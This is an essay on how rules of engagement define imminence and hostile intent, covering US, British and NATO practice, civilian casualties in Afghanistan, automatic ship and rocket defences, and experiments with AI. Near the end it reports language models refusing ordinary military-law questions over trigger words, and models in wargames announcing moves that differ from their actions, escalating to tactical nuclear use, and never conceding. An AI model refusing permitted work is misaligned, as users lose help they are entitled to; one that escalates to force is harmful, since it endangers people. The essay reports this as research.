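A navy has to tell its captains beforehand when they may fire, so it can't leave the word "imminent" undefined and argue about it after using force, as a government can. American drafters have been turning imminence into standing instructions for more than forty years, and the results in Iraq and Afghanistan give some idea of how such a rule works in practice.

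### From peacetime rules to standing rules

In 1979 American rules of engagement were scattered across many documents. Hays Parks, a government lawyer who helped to write their replacements, described the disorganisation as "only slightly short of anarchy" in a 1989 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. In 1981 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, approved a single set of peacetime rules for forces at sea. They extended the rules to air and land forces in 1986 and revised them in 1988. The rules allowed a unit to defend itself against a hostile act or a show of hostile intent, and commanders could add measures from a list to suit a particular mission.

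Captains therefore already had the right to fire first when an Iraqi missile attack crippled the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf in May 1987. Afterwards, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules stressing that they need not wait for the first shot and that they had a duty to protect their crews. Parks blamed the *Stark*'s losses on a failure to follow procedures, so on his account the revision mainly changed emphasis. But emphasis can matter under pressure, and when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner the following year, the official inquiry mentioned the thought of the *Stark* among the human factors at work.

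Standing rules replaced the peacetime rules in 1994. In August 2023, the Department of Defense (2023) released the June 2005 version in response to an information request, with large parts blacked out. An Army legal handbook had announced a revision for 2014, but the released text was still the 2005 version.

### What the 2005 rules define

A hostile act, under these rules, is "an attack or other use of force" against the United States, its forces, or other people and property they have orders to protect. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against any of them. Whether force is imminent depends on "all facts and circumstances known to US forces at the time", and people at any level may decide. The definition ends: "Imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous." Put together, the rule is roughly this:

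> A unit may fire in self-defence if (i) someone attacks it or threatens to, (ii) any threatened attack is imminent, judged by the facts the unit knows, and (iii) the unit uses no more force than a decisive response requires.

Much of this fits the wider law. The limit to known facts matches the duty to judge a state on the information it had. Condition (iii) follows the purposive reading of proportionality by allowing a response more intense than the attack if that is needed to stop it.

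Under the rules, necessity exists whenever there is a hostile act or hostile intent, so a unit that has found hostile intent has found necessity by definition. Alternatives to force appear only in a separate guideline, under which troops should warn the other side and let it withdraw "when time and circumstances permit". A program built on this text would therefore lack the separate test of necessity that the International Court of Justice applies.

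The second part of the definition of hostile intent covers threats of force to impede a unit's mission. It omits the word "imminent", so a program that followed the text literally would not require imminence in those cases. The hostile intent test also does not apply once a senior authority has declared a force hostile. Troops may then attack its members without waiting for any sign of intent, so the question becomes who belongs to the force.

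The sentence about "immediate or instantaneous" has attracted the most criticism. According to *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, none of the four earlier versions of the standing rules contained it. Major Eric Montalvo, a Marine lawyer, traced it to the Bush administration's 2002 strategy of acting earlier against threats. But the clinic also found the same sentence in rules from May 2000 for troops helping the police against drug smugglers inside the United States. The 2002 strategy can therefore explain, at most, why the drafters extended the sentence to soldiers abroad.

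### Signs of intent at sea and in the air

The 2005 text lists behaviour that might demonstrate hostile intent, but those lists are blacked out in the released copy. *Rules of Engagement* (1993), an unclassified guide by Phillips, a Canadian naval officer, explains such secrecy: an enemy who knew what a unit would treat as hostile, and how it would respond, could plan accordingly.

The guide still roughly shows what such lists cover. For ships and aircraft, the signs of hostile intent are mostly electronic signals and movements. A crew that switches on a fire-control radar, which directs weapons onto a target, may be about to shoot, and Phillips thought the rules should ideally name the frequencies that a particular enemy's weapons use. Pointing an optically guided weapon is a similar sign. Course, speed and altitude matter in combination. In January 1989, two American F-14 crews turned away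 from two approaching Libyan MiG-23s five times, and each time the Libyans turned back towards them. The lead American crew then fired.

The censors left untouched a list of reasons for doubt when the possible threat is an aircraft. Before firing, American forces must consider that identification is difficult, that civilian aircraft may be present, and that the crew may be lost, in distress, defecting or under the control of hijackers. When feasible, a fighter should go and look. These are instructions to search for an innocent explanation, and almost every sign of hostile intent has one:

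| Sign | Hostile explanation | Innocent or ambiguous explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flying straight at a fleet | Attack or reconnaissance | Airliner on its normal route |
| Missile boat with a launcher door open | About to fire | Show of force |
| Car that ignores warnings at a checkpoint | Suicide bomber | Failed brakes, loud radio, woman in labour |
| Man digging beside a road at night | Planting a bomb | Farmer avoiding the heat |
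| Man on a phone watching a patrol | Directing an attack | Call to his family |

### Why the drafters refused a conclusive list

Unredacted sentences in the chapters on sea and air operations state that "no list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent". The chapter on space adds that its chart of signs is not a "checklist". Parks, who had tried to write such a list, defended the same choice in 1989. He wrote that the rules would never contain a line that, "once crossed, automatically authorizes the use of force", except the one an enemy crosses by firing first. He thought no other such line existed because no drafter could foresee every situation, which is the problem Hart called ignorance of fact.

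Parks's account of an American naval exercise off Libya in August 1981 shows how a conclusive list, one that required force whenever the listed signs appeared, might have started a war. On the first day, American fighters intercepted more than a hundred Libyan aircraft, and Parks believed that every one showed clear signs of hostile intent. The Americans held their fire, and the Libyan pilots were probably only showing off. The next morning two Libyan aircraft fired missiles, and American pilots shot them down. At the time, a Libyan missile boat with a launcher door open was within range of an American destroyer. The destroyer had its weapons aimed and the rules allowed it to fire, but it did not, and the boat closed the door and left.

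The British nearly shot down an airliner during the Falklands War of 1982. An Argentine Boeing 707 had been shadowing their fleet, and London had given Admiral Sandy Woodward permission to shoot it down within a certain range. One evening a large aircraft approached. It matched the 707's expected height, speed, radar and general behaviour, and Woodward's staff knew of no scheduled flight in the area. About twenty seconds before he would have given the order to fire, his staff checked its track and found it was on a direct line from Durban to Rio de Janeiro. It was a Brazilian airliner. Phillips quotes Woodward as later thinking he had been looking for a reason not to shoot. The criteria for shooting did not include a check for routes between distant airports. A computer could have done that check faster than his staff did, but only if somebody had thought to include it.

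Parks distinguished between what the law allows, what the rules allow and what a commander chooses to do. In 1981 the law and the rules both allowed American forces to fire at the missile boat, but the commander chose not to. If a decision aid displayed "hostile intent: yes", it would mean only that the crew was allowed to fire, though a tired crew could easily read it as advice to do so.

Lower levels of command are less firm in refusing to treat signs as conclusive. In *Rules of Engagement for Land Forces* (1994), Martins, an Army lawyer, described orders that contain "hostility criteria". Such an order might treat a foreign soldier aiming a machine gun from a prepared position as showing hostile intent, whatever he means to do. This is a rule in the strict sense, because it replaces a state of mind with something a sentry can see. Martins counted as many as nine levels of command that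 could amplify the rules before they reached a soldier. Software that had only the Joint Chiefs' text would therefore lack most of what a soldier receives.

### Warnings as a test

If observation cannot establish intent, a unit can try to provoke some evidence. The naval version begins with a question by radio and a request to stop, followed by warning shots, then shots to disable the ship. American soldiers at checkpoints in Iraq and Afghanistan learned a sequence known as the "5 Ss". The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic gives one version:

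1. Shout, or signal by hand or horn.
2. Shock with something harmless, such as a dazzling laser.
3. Show the weapon and the intention to use it.
4. Take a split second to look again.
5. Shoot to disable or eliminate the threat.

Practice varied. A sergeant who served in Iraq described shining a laser on the ground in front of a car and then on its windscreen, firing a warning shot to one side, then shooting at the engine, and only then shooting at the windscreen.

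An earlier version of the 5 Ss told soldiers how much force to use once they had identified hostile intent. The later version used the steps to find out whether there was hostile intent. This is sensible because a warning gives an innocent driver a reason to behave differently from an attacker. An Army lawyer told the clinic that if a driver keeps speeding, the inference is that the driver has seen the shot, knows the rules and is breaking them on purpose.

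Each part of that inference can fail. Soldiers told the clinic about drivers who had never seen a checkpoint, drivers with the radio on or without their glasses, a driver rushing a pregnant woman to hospital, and one whose brakes had failed. Those drivers did not notice the warning, did not understand it or could not obey it. One officer estimated that nine times out of ten, someone who came too close wasn't paying attention.

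The sentry also has little time. A car at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 17 metres a second. If the sentry first challenges it at 150 metres, it arrives in nine seconds, which leaves less than two seconds for each of the five steps. A machine could time the steps and record whether the car slowed after each one, but it would still have to determine whether the driver had heard.

### The same words in British and NATO rules

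*When Looks Could Kill* (2017), a study by Gaston of American, British, French and German practice in Afghanistan, reproduces part of a presentation for British troops. Rule 421 allowed them to attack anyone demonstrating hostile intent "not constituting an imminent attack". Rule 422 allowed them to attack anyone committing a hostile act short of an actual attack, such as laying mines on a route that NATO forces were likely to use.

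American soldiers learned that hostile intent means force is imminent, but for British soldiers under Rule 421 it meant a threat that was not yet imminent. British soldiers could always defend themselves against an imminent attack, but they needed a commander's authorisation to use offensive force under Rules 421 and 422. By May 2009 the British commander in Helmand had given all his land forces standing authorisation, though a commander could withdraw it. A coalition system with a single "hostile intent" data field would therefore mix two different legal claims.

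NATO defines "imminent" as "manifest, instant and overwhelming", according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic. This is close to the wording of Webster's letter about the *Caroline*. The Sanremo handbook, a set of model rules that the International Institute of Humanitarian Law published in 2009, instead requires an identifiable threat that shows both capability and intention.

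The American rules of 2005 use almost the same pair of conditions, but only in the chapters on troops at home and guards at military bases. The clinic found no explanation in the document for defining an imminent threat in two ways. The two-part test would have helped in some real cases. An American platoon commander in Afghanistan fired an anti-tank missile at four women cutting grass on a hilltop because he mistook their sickles for weapons. In Helmand, American soldiers shot a man crossing a river with a yellow fuel can because they associated such cans with home-made bombs. Carrying a suspicious object is at most evidence of capability. Under the two-part test, the soldiers would also have had to point to something that showed an intention to attack.

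### Whose law governs a unit's self-defence

The differences between allies stem from the unsettled question of where a soldier's right of self-defence comes from. The law of armed conflict does not mention this right, and Gaston describes three theories. France, Germany and Britain derive it from national criminal law, so a soldier abroad has much the same right as a citizen at home. The United States derives it from the state's own right of self-defence, so the law on resorting to force governs a patrol's actions as well as the state's own decisions. Others hold that unit self-defence has become a separate rule of customary law.

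Under the American theory, the dispute over the last window of opportunity extends to individual soldiers. A military lawyer who served in eastern Afghanistan described men carrying what looked like weapons across the Pakistani border at a known transfer point, with no troops nearby. He said some commanders would fire in self-defence because they might not get another chance. A German commander gave the example of a known bomb-maker working so far away that the bomb could not reach any troops for days. Americans would consider the bomb-maker a lawful target, but Germans would not.

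The American theory also fits the American view that any unlawful use of force is an armed attack. A government that accepts the International Court's higher threshold would have trouble calling a few shots at a patrol an armed attack, so it needs another legal basis for letting the patrol shoot back. Criminal law provides one, but with peacetime limits. French soldiers may respond only to an attack that is under way or immediately about to happen, and they must be able to identify the attacker. Many European soldiers were even more restrained because they feared prosecution at home.

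Gaston is more worried about where the American theory leads. In March 2016 the United States bombed a training camp in Somalia and killed an estimated 150 fighters, saying they were about to attack African Union troops whom American forces were supporting. In June 2017 American forces in Syria shot down a Syrian fighter jet and an Iranian drone, again citing hostile intent or the defence of forces on the ground. Governments would ordinarily make decisions of that size. If a rule written for sentries can justify them, a decision aid built for the same purpose could in effect be used for advice on war.

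### What happened in Iraq and Afghanistan

The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic interviewed about 50 people, mostly soldiers and veterans of the two wars, and studied public military documents. Gaston drew on more than 75 interviews and usually asked about the same five situations, such as a man digging or an unarmed man on a phone. The studies are not independent, because Gaston's first round of interviews came from the clinic's 2012 project. Both quote an investigator, probably the same person, who called hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of the civilian casualties that American forces caused.

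The clinic's main finding was that the rule leaves too much to individual judgement. A Marine lawyer told its researchers, "You know it when you see it". Brigadier General Richard Gross, then the senior lawyer to the Joint Chiefs, said that hostile intent was "going to look different to everybody". The clinic also complained that the rule was too broad. An Army lawyer who had served in both wars thought the American definition of "imminent", read literally, "almost goes to infinity".

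Gaston found that American soldiers fired sooner than their allies and relied more on self-defence. Several of the Americans said that early in the Iraq war, troops in some areas routinely shot people digging at night. "Just having a shovel was enough", one commander recalled. Soldiers later learned that Iraqi farmers dig at night to avoid the heat. An American lawyer guessed in 2012 that perhaps a third of people had once considered such digging hostile, and that nobody still did. The text of the rule had not changed, but soldiers had learned how often the digging was innocent. A list of hostile signs drawn up in 2003 would have preserved their early mistake.

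Some interviewees defended American practice. A German soldier said the Americans he served with could respond to force more often, but in a way that "matched reality". American units also had more electronic eavesdropping and live translation than their allies, so they sometimes had a better idea of what a man on a phone was doing.

Neither study could count the deaths that mistaken judgments of intent caused. The clinic relied on figures from the UN mission in Afghanistan for the kinds of operation in which such judgments are common:

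| Civilian deaths caused by pro-government forces | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air strikes | 552 | 359 | 171 | 187 | 126 | 118 |
| Searches and night raids | not recorded | 98 | 80 | 63 | 54 | 37 |
| Checkpoints and convoys | 41 | 36 | 45 | 38 | 14 | 31 |
| All operations | 828 | 596 | 440 | 410 | 316 | 341 |

The three kinds of operation account for 2,050 of the 2,931 deaths, or 70%. These figures include planned air strikes and the actions of Afghan forces, so they do not measure how many deaths resulted from misread intent. But a 2013 Defense Department study found that mistaking civilians for the enemy was the primary cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and that the mistake often began with a wrong perception of hostile intent.

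### Whether tighter orders saved lives

From 2008, the American generals commanding NATO forces in Afghanistan issued directives to reduce civilian deaths. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal told leaders to limit air strikes on residential areas, and in 2010 he set conditions for night raids. In 2012, after an air strike killed 18 civilians, General John Allen allowed strikes on homes only in self-defence and only when no other option remained.

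Deaths from air strikes fell by 69% between 2008 and 2010. The UN mission partly credited McChrystal's directive for the first year's fall. Its figures aren't adjusted for the amount of fighting, but foreign troop numbers were rising sharply in those years, so withdrawal can't explain the early decline. The later figures are harder to interpret because foreign forces were leaving.

The record at checkpoints is less encouraging. The UN mission credited new guidance with reducing deaths there in 2008, but the annual death toll stayed near 40 until 2011. It dropped to 14 in 2012, when revised procedures came in, and rose to 31 in 2013, when Afghan forces caused most of the deaths.

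The public parts of the directives restricted particular weapons and places, or required steps such as working with Afghan troops and consulting local elders, but they did not redefine hostile intent. The largest measured improvement therefore came from limiting what soldiers could do about a suspected threat. A machine could check many of the directives' conditions, such as whether a building is a home or whether an Afghan unit is present, much more easily than it could judge a person's intentions.

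Soldiers could get around the directives' limits on offensive force by invoking self-defence, which the directives restricted far less because Americans regard it as a right that policy cannot take away. Gaston suggests that the directives may have led soldiers to rely on self-defence more often. A system that applied strict conditions to one legal category and loose ones to another could similarly lead the officers who choose the category to use the looser one more often.

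It is harder to establish whether the restraint harmed troops. One British soldier told Gaston that a narrow right of self-defence meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". Another complained of fighting with one hand tied behind his back. These are personal accounts, and casualty totals would not settle the question either, because American deaths rose in 2009 and 2010 while many more soldiers were doing much more fighting.

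### Hesitation, exploitation and excuse

Martins illustrated the opposite dangers with two cases. In October 1983 a truck circled a car park near the Marine barracks in Beirut, crashed through a wire barrier and drove at the building. The sentries had no magazines in their rifles. One loaded his but did not fire, and the truck bomb killed 241 people. Marines guarding the American embassy had received new rules after a bombing there in April, but those at the barracks had not, and an official commission criticised the failure to extend the rules to them. In Somalia in 1993 an American soldier killed an unarmed man who was running away, and said he had meant to fire a warning shot. A court-martial convicted him of negligent homicide, though a senior officer later set the verdict aside. His platoon had received no training on the written rules.

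Supporters of open criteria fear more attacks like the Beirut bombing. A soldier who has to check a situation against a list may die while doing so, and an enemy who learns the list can exploit it. Taliban fighters discovered that some NATO troops were not allowed to shoot an unarmed man, so they fired and then dropped their weapons. In the Central African Republic, armed gangs who knew how little French soldiers were allowed to do threw pieces of their victims' flesh at the soldiers.

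Critics answer that open criteria excuse almost any mistake. Military and civilian lawyers told Gaston that shootings justified as self-defence were harder to investigate, because investigators deferred to what the soldier had perceived. The clinic proposed fairly modest changes: a narrower definition of "imminent" and more detailed guidance. It accepted that some subjectivity would remain.

The evidence favours the critics on the definition. The same American document already contained the capability-and-intention test. Applying that test abroad would have ruled out force based only on an object in someone's hands, without requiring soldiers to wait for a shot. The evidence does not favour a list of signs that automatically permits force, because the Libyan aircraft, the Brazilian airliner and the Iraqi farmers would all have met a plausible list.

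Martins instead proposed a few simple rules and a great deal of practice with realistic scenarios. He thought military lawyers wrote rules of engagement as if they were legislation, forgetting that people under fire act on what training has drilled into them. Software isn't impaired by fear and always has its instructions available, so it could apply longer rules than a frightened sentry can. That removes his objection to detailed criteria but strengthens the objection that an enemy could learn them by approaching repeatedly and noting when the defender responds, since a machine that reacts the same way every time is easier to study.

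## Rules and models that machines already apply

For more than forty years, warships have carried machines that can fire without human help. The Phalanx, an American system from the early 1980s, combines a rapid-fire gun with its own radar. In automatic mode, its computer checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its speed is within set limits, and whether it could still turn and hit the ship. If all three are true, the gun fires. The program receives no information about who sent the object or why.

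*An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) traces the growth of ship self-defence systems to missile attacks on three ships: the Israeli destroyer *Elath*, the British destroyer *Sheffield* in the Falklands War, and the *Stark*. The attack on the *Stark* showed that a ship might have to respond instantly even when its country was not at war.

### Automatic fire at sea

A missile that skims the waves stays hidden from a ship behind the curve of the Earth until it is about 10 nautical miles away. If it flies at half a mile a second, it hits the ship 20 seconds later. Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001) write in *Integrated Ship Defense* that a manual decision typically takes 15 seconds, which leaves five seconds for everything else, including the interceptor's flight.

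The ship will probably also need more than one shot at each missile. Extra attempts help, as they do with repeated strikes on a missile site. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of stopping all *N* missiles within *M* attempts each is (1 − (1 − *p*)ᴹ)ᴺ. If two missiles arrive together and each attempt has an 83% chance of success, the ship escapes unharmed 69% of the time with one attempt per missile and 99% of the time with three. A crew that spends 15 seconds deciding loses most of those extra attempts.

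On ships with the Ship Self-Defense System, which the US Navy first deployed in 1997, officers set conditions in advance, called "doctrine", under which the system may engage a target automatically or with their approval. Whitely illustrates this with a fictional night attack. An aircraft leaves the stream of commercial traffic, and the system changes its label from "unknown, assumed friendly" to "unknown, assumed hostile". When missiles separate from the aircraft, the system changes the label to "positive hostile" and alerts the officers, who at first approve each engagement and then let the system fire automatically.

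An aircraft is labelled suspect when it leaves an air route, but the label becomes certain only when the aircraft releases a weapon. By then the attack has begun, so force is lawful even under the strict test of imminence.

Aegis, the system on American cruisers and destroyers, works on a larger scale. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as automated "from detection to kill" and able to track more than 100 targets. Crews use doctrine to set which targets the system may engage without waiting for the crew. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, an American specification for combat-system manuals, lists the main factors in evaluating a threat as its position relative to the defended zone, identity, course, speed and altitude. The list does not include intent, and radar can measure every factor on it except identity.

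Land-based Patriot missile batteries have an automatic mode in which they fire unless an operator intervenes. They sort objects largely by how the objects fly, which suits ballistic missiles better than aircraft. In 2003, they shot down two allied jets.

### Iron Dome

Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, defends towns against rockets. Its central rule is short:

> Intercept a rocket only if its predicted point of impact lies in a protected area.

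The system applies the rule in five steps:

1. A radar detects the rocket, at ranges of up to about 45 miles.
2. A computer plots its path and predicts where it will land.
3. The computer compares that point with a map of protected areas. As CBS News' *How Israel's Iron Dome intercepts rockets* explains, the system lets rockets fall if they are heading for empty ground.
4. For the others, it calculates possible interceptions. Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated* reports more than 800 solutions for each target within a few seconds, all of which must respect no-fire zones and avoid friendly aircraft.
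5. It proposes the best solution to an operator.

The second step is possible because simple physics determines an unguided rocket's path once its motor burns out. Without air resistance, a rocket that leaves at speed *v* and angle *θ* lands at a distance of *v*² sin 2*θ* / *g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 300 metres a second and 45 degrees, that is about 9.2 kilometres. If the radar overestimates the speed by 1%, the predicted landing point is about 185 metres too far away, so the map needs a margin around each town. The real calculation must also allow for drag and wind, but it does not need information about anyone's plans.

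According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iron Dome*, Hamas launched more than 1,500 rockets in the 2012 fighting, and the Israelis judged 400 of them to be threats. The remaining rockets, more than 1,100, needed no interceptor. The government said Iron Dome intercepted 85% of the 400, or about 340.

The rule is narrower than the law because it is designed to save interceptors. A rocket heading for an empty field is still part of an attack, and Israel could lawfully shoot it down. The rule also depends on a human value judgment, because somebody has to draw the map and decide whether a farm or an isolated village counts as a protected area.

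### Why the rules work on rockets

Changing the target one feature at a time shows what these systems depend on. An unguided rocket follows a fixed path with nobody on board, and a mistaken interception only wastes a missile and causes some falling debris. A cruise missile can turn, so the computer must keep recalculating its path, but speed and height still identify it quite well. The supersonic missile in Prengaman's example flies at 1,800 knots just above the sea, which no airliner does.

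If the target has a pilot, both advantages disappear. The pilot may turn away at the last moment, many innocent aircraft fly at the same speed and height, and a mistake kills people. A small boat is even harder to judge, because a suicide bomber and a fisherman may use the same kind of boat and take the same route.

The law also treats unmanned objects differently. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) examines when American law lets a person use force against a robot. A robot is property and has no right to preserve itself, so a person may destroy one in response to a lesser threat than would justify deadly force against a human. This is domestic criminal law, but the same reasoning makes it easier to justify shooting down a drone than a crewed aircraft. It doesn't settle whether the drone's approach gives a state the right to retaliate against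 whoever sent it.

Prengaman and colleagues describe two kinds of false engagement. In one, the system fires at something that isn't there, such as radar clutter or a duplicate track of a real missile. This wastes ammunition, and a captain who loses confidence in the system may turn off the automatic mode when the ship needs it. In the other, the system fires at a real object that is no threat, such as a friendly aircraft. The engineers tolerate fewer errors when the possible damage is greater, so they accept more mistakes in pointing a tracking radar than in launching a missile.

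These systems are successful partly because they seldom have to judge imminence at all. They respond to weapons already in flight.

### A machine that can only say no

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tried to put more of the law into a machine. In work for the US Army published from 2007, he designed an "ethical governor" that sits between the part of a robot that proposes to fire and the weapon. The governor turns sensor data into statements about the target and its surroundings, then checks them against coded constraints, some of which forbid force and some of which require it. The robot may fire only if at least one constraint requires force and none forbids it. Finally, the governor searches for the weapon and aim that would achieve the result with the least harm to civilians.

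In one demonstration, a simulated drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, much as a real American drone had in Afghanistan in 2006. A constraint protected cemeteries, so the governor blocked the strike. That constraint is easy to code because a cemetery has boundaries on a map. A constraint that forbade force except against an imminent attack would need another part of the robot to determine first whether an attack was imminent.

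A governor that can only block force will never start a fight, but in self-defence, holding fire can also lead to deaths, as it did at the Marine barracks in Beirut. A design that treats inaction as safe suits a drone searching for targets better than a sentry guarding a building.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a more elaborate version, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Rules of engagement and the commander's intent become clauses attached to a registered AI system, and a separate check applies them before the system acts. The check can allow the act, deny it or escalate it to a named officer. For the gravest engagements, several officers' checks would all have to allow the act. The architecture also records each verdict, which would help a government explain its actions afterwards.

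Blycha and colleagues use the example of a search-and-rescue drone that loses radio contact in the mountains. An onboard chip checks each manoeuvre against the mission plan, and the drone's authority lapses at limits the planners set before launch. Such limits suit conditions like area and time, which the drone can measure. They leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

Escalation, in which the machine refers an unclear case to a person, improves on a plain yes or no. A government with a week to decide could use it often, but a ship under missile attack could not, because the officer would need 15 of the 20 seconds available.

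### A rule with two exceptions

Most legal rules have exceptions, which ordinary logic handles badly. If a program contains the statements "every silent, approaching aircraft is hostile" and "no airliner is hostile", a silent, approaching airliner produces a contradiction. In a defeasible logic, by contrast, a rule supports a conclusion only until a stronger rule defeats it. A short rule on hostile intent might look like this:

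> R1. An aircraft that approaches the ship and ignores a warning shows hostile intent.
> R2. An aircraft in distress does not show hostile intent.
> R3. An airliner does not show hostile intent.
> R2 and R3 defeat R1.

Suppose an aircraft approaches and does not answer. R1 applies, and the program reports hostile intent. If a distress call then arrives, R2 defeats R1 and the program withdraws its conclusion. A programmer can add further exceptions without rewriting R1, and can add an exception to an exception, such as one for an "airliner" that switches on a fire-control radar. An officer can see which rule produced the conclusion.

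The word "ignores" in R1 is hard to apply because the ship's log shows only that no reply came, and a pilot who never heard the warning has not ignored it. A lawyer would probably amend R1 to cover a warning that the crew could *reasonably* be expected to have heard. R2 needs a similar change, because the captain cannot see into the cockpit and can act only on *reasonable* grounds for believing that the aircraft is in distress. The program can use the logic to work out what follows if those grounds exist, but not to determine whether they exist.

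The program also needs an instruction for missing information. If it treats distress as absent unless something indicates it, R1 stands and the captain may fire on an airliner with a dead radio. If it must rule out distress first, R1 will almost never stand, because any silent aircraft may have a dead radio. Depending on this instruction, the same three rules can make a ship too quick to fire or leave it unable to defend itself. In law, the word "reasonable" determines how much checking the captain must do in the time available.

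Zhu and colleagues show how much judging imminence depends on unstated assumptions. Under American law, a person may defend himself if he reasonably believes that harm is imminent, even if he is wrong, and his past experience may count. Courts judge such claims partly by shared understandings of how people behave. In *Rowe v. United States*, a man kicked another and stepped back, and the other then came at him with a knife. The first man regained his right of self-defence because people generally understand stepping back as a sign of withdrawing from a fight.

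No such understandings exist yet for robots. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly, but trusted a person more when he approached slowly. A programmer who wanted to code "reasonable" would have to write down norms that judges seldom need to state, and there may be no such norms for a drone that stops two miles from a warship and hovers.

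A designer can fill the gap with a list of signs, but that brings back all the problems of the 20-mile rule. A person can fill it instead, if there is time. The only other option is a trained model.

### Reading intent from movement

Models that infer intent usually start with measurements like those an air-defence computer uses, such as how near an aircraft will pass if it holds its course. An aircraft 20 miles north of a ship and 3 miles east of it, flying due south at 8 miles a minute, will pass 3 miles away in two and a half minutes. The model combines a series of such figures with height, changes in speed and radar signals. It then compares the pattern with past examples and assigns it to a class such as attack, surveillance or transit.

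A model trained on normal behaviour can work well for detecting unusual behaviour. For example, a model trained on thousands of flights along a route will detect one that leaves it. But an unusual flight is not necessarily hostile, and a careful attacker will try to look ordinary.

Because real attacks are rare, developers often train such models on simulated ones, in which someone has scripted how the attacker flies. High accuracy on more simulated flights then shows mainly that the model has learned the scriptwriter's assumptions about how attackers fly.

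Real recordings are hard to label well. If each flight were labelled by its outcome, a model trained on the first day of the 1981 exercise off Libya would have learned that signs of hostile intent were harmless, which proved false the next morning. Labels that recorded whether a reasonable officer would have felt threatened would be closer to the law, but officers would have to label each flight and would not always agree.

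The same movement can also mean different things to the one making it and the one seeing it. Zhu and colleagues imagine a robot that keeps a polite distance behind someone walking home at night, then speeds up to pass. Its designers would call this considerate, but the walker may well see a stalker about to strike. Many encounters between rival navies are similar, and a model that has only tracking data cannot determine which side has misunderstood.

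### Language models as lawyers

Language models can read radio transcripts, diplomatic messages and the rules themselves, so they could in principle apply the word "reasonable" without a list. Recent experiments have tested parts of that ability.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military law, rules of engagement and ethics regulations. The best, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, averaged 95.4%, and the weakest scored 81.1%. Hostile intent was one of the twelve categories, but the questions test recall of the rules. One question is how much force a unit may use once it has identified hostile intent, and the correct answer closely follows the wording of the rule. The hard part for a captain is deciding whether there is hostile intent at all. A few models also refused questions, apparently because terms such as "engage" or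 "hostile intent" triggered their safety filters, which would make them useless on a ship under attack.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, asking nine models what to do in anonymous scenarios based on 136 engagements since 1945. Three military lawyers broke the law of armed conflict down into checklists, which a panel of three language models used to score the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of the decisions where a legal constraint applied, compared with 31% for the small model Llama-3.2-3B. Most violations occurred when a model failed to identify that the law applied.

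A ship that loses its satellite link would need a model small enough to run on board. The small models in this experiment took about 30 seconds to answer on a laptop. Compressing them cut this to 17 to 20 seconds, still about as long as a supersonic missile takes to arrive. It also reduced Llama's compliance to 7.5%.

The checklists made it possible to score the answers, but writing them meant deciding in advance what the law required. That is defensible where military lawyers largely agree, as they do about attacks on hospitals. A checklist for imminence would have to adopt the temporal test, the last-window test or a competing test, and a high score would show only that the model had applied the chosen test.

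Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, come closest to a test of self-defence law, although for individuals. They collected 3,412 South Korean criminal cases that ended in acquittal. The court documents describe the facts largely as the prosecution saw them. An earlier system trained to predict verdicts wrongly predicted convictions for 83% of these defendants. Jeong and Lee then had a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, play both a judge and a defence lawyer who challenged the judge at every stage. With this method, the error rate was 17%. In their illustration, the judge first rejects a claim of self-defence, then accepts it after the lawyer points to details such as the imminence of the attack.

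In another set of cases, adding the lawyer cut wrongful convictions from 53% to 11% but raised wrongful acquittals from 4% to 34%. Jeong and Lee accept that the lawyer mostly shifts the threshold for conviction and does not improve the reasoning. A government's file on an enemy resembles a prosecutor's account, since officials who fear an attack have selected the facts. A model given only that file may find an attack imminent too often, and adding an opposing advocate may make it do so too rarely. Showing a minister both arguments seems safer than showing only the model's verdict.

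### Language models in a crisis

Other experiments put models in charge of states. In an early one, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), five models each ran eight imaginary countries for two simulated weeks. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five escalated, in no predictable pattern.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full-scale nuclear war was rare. No model chose any of the eight concession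 options, even when it was losing. The game rewarded victory, which may explain some of this, but an AI adviser that behaved the same way would be poor at finding the alternatives to force that necessity requires a state to consider.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time in games with no time limit, and every time in games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, the result matters for the last-window test, because applying it involves telling a decision-maker that time is running out. A model that becomes more aggressive when told this would tend to recommend force just when careful judgement is most needed.

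Payne's prediction step is also the closest these experiments come to a judgment about imminence. The models predicted fairly well in games without a deadline. In one game with a deadline, Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's long record of restraint and predicted a conventional mobilisation on the final turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a nuclear campaign, which the simulation's rule for random accidents then turned into all-out war. A government that relied on an opponent's past conduct could make the same mistake about timing.

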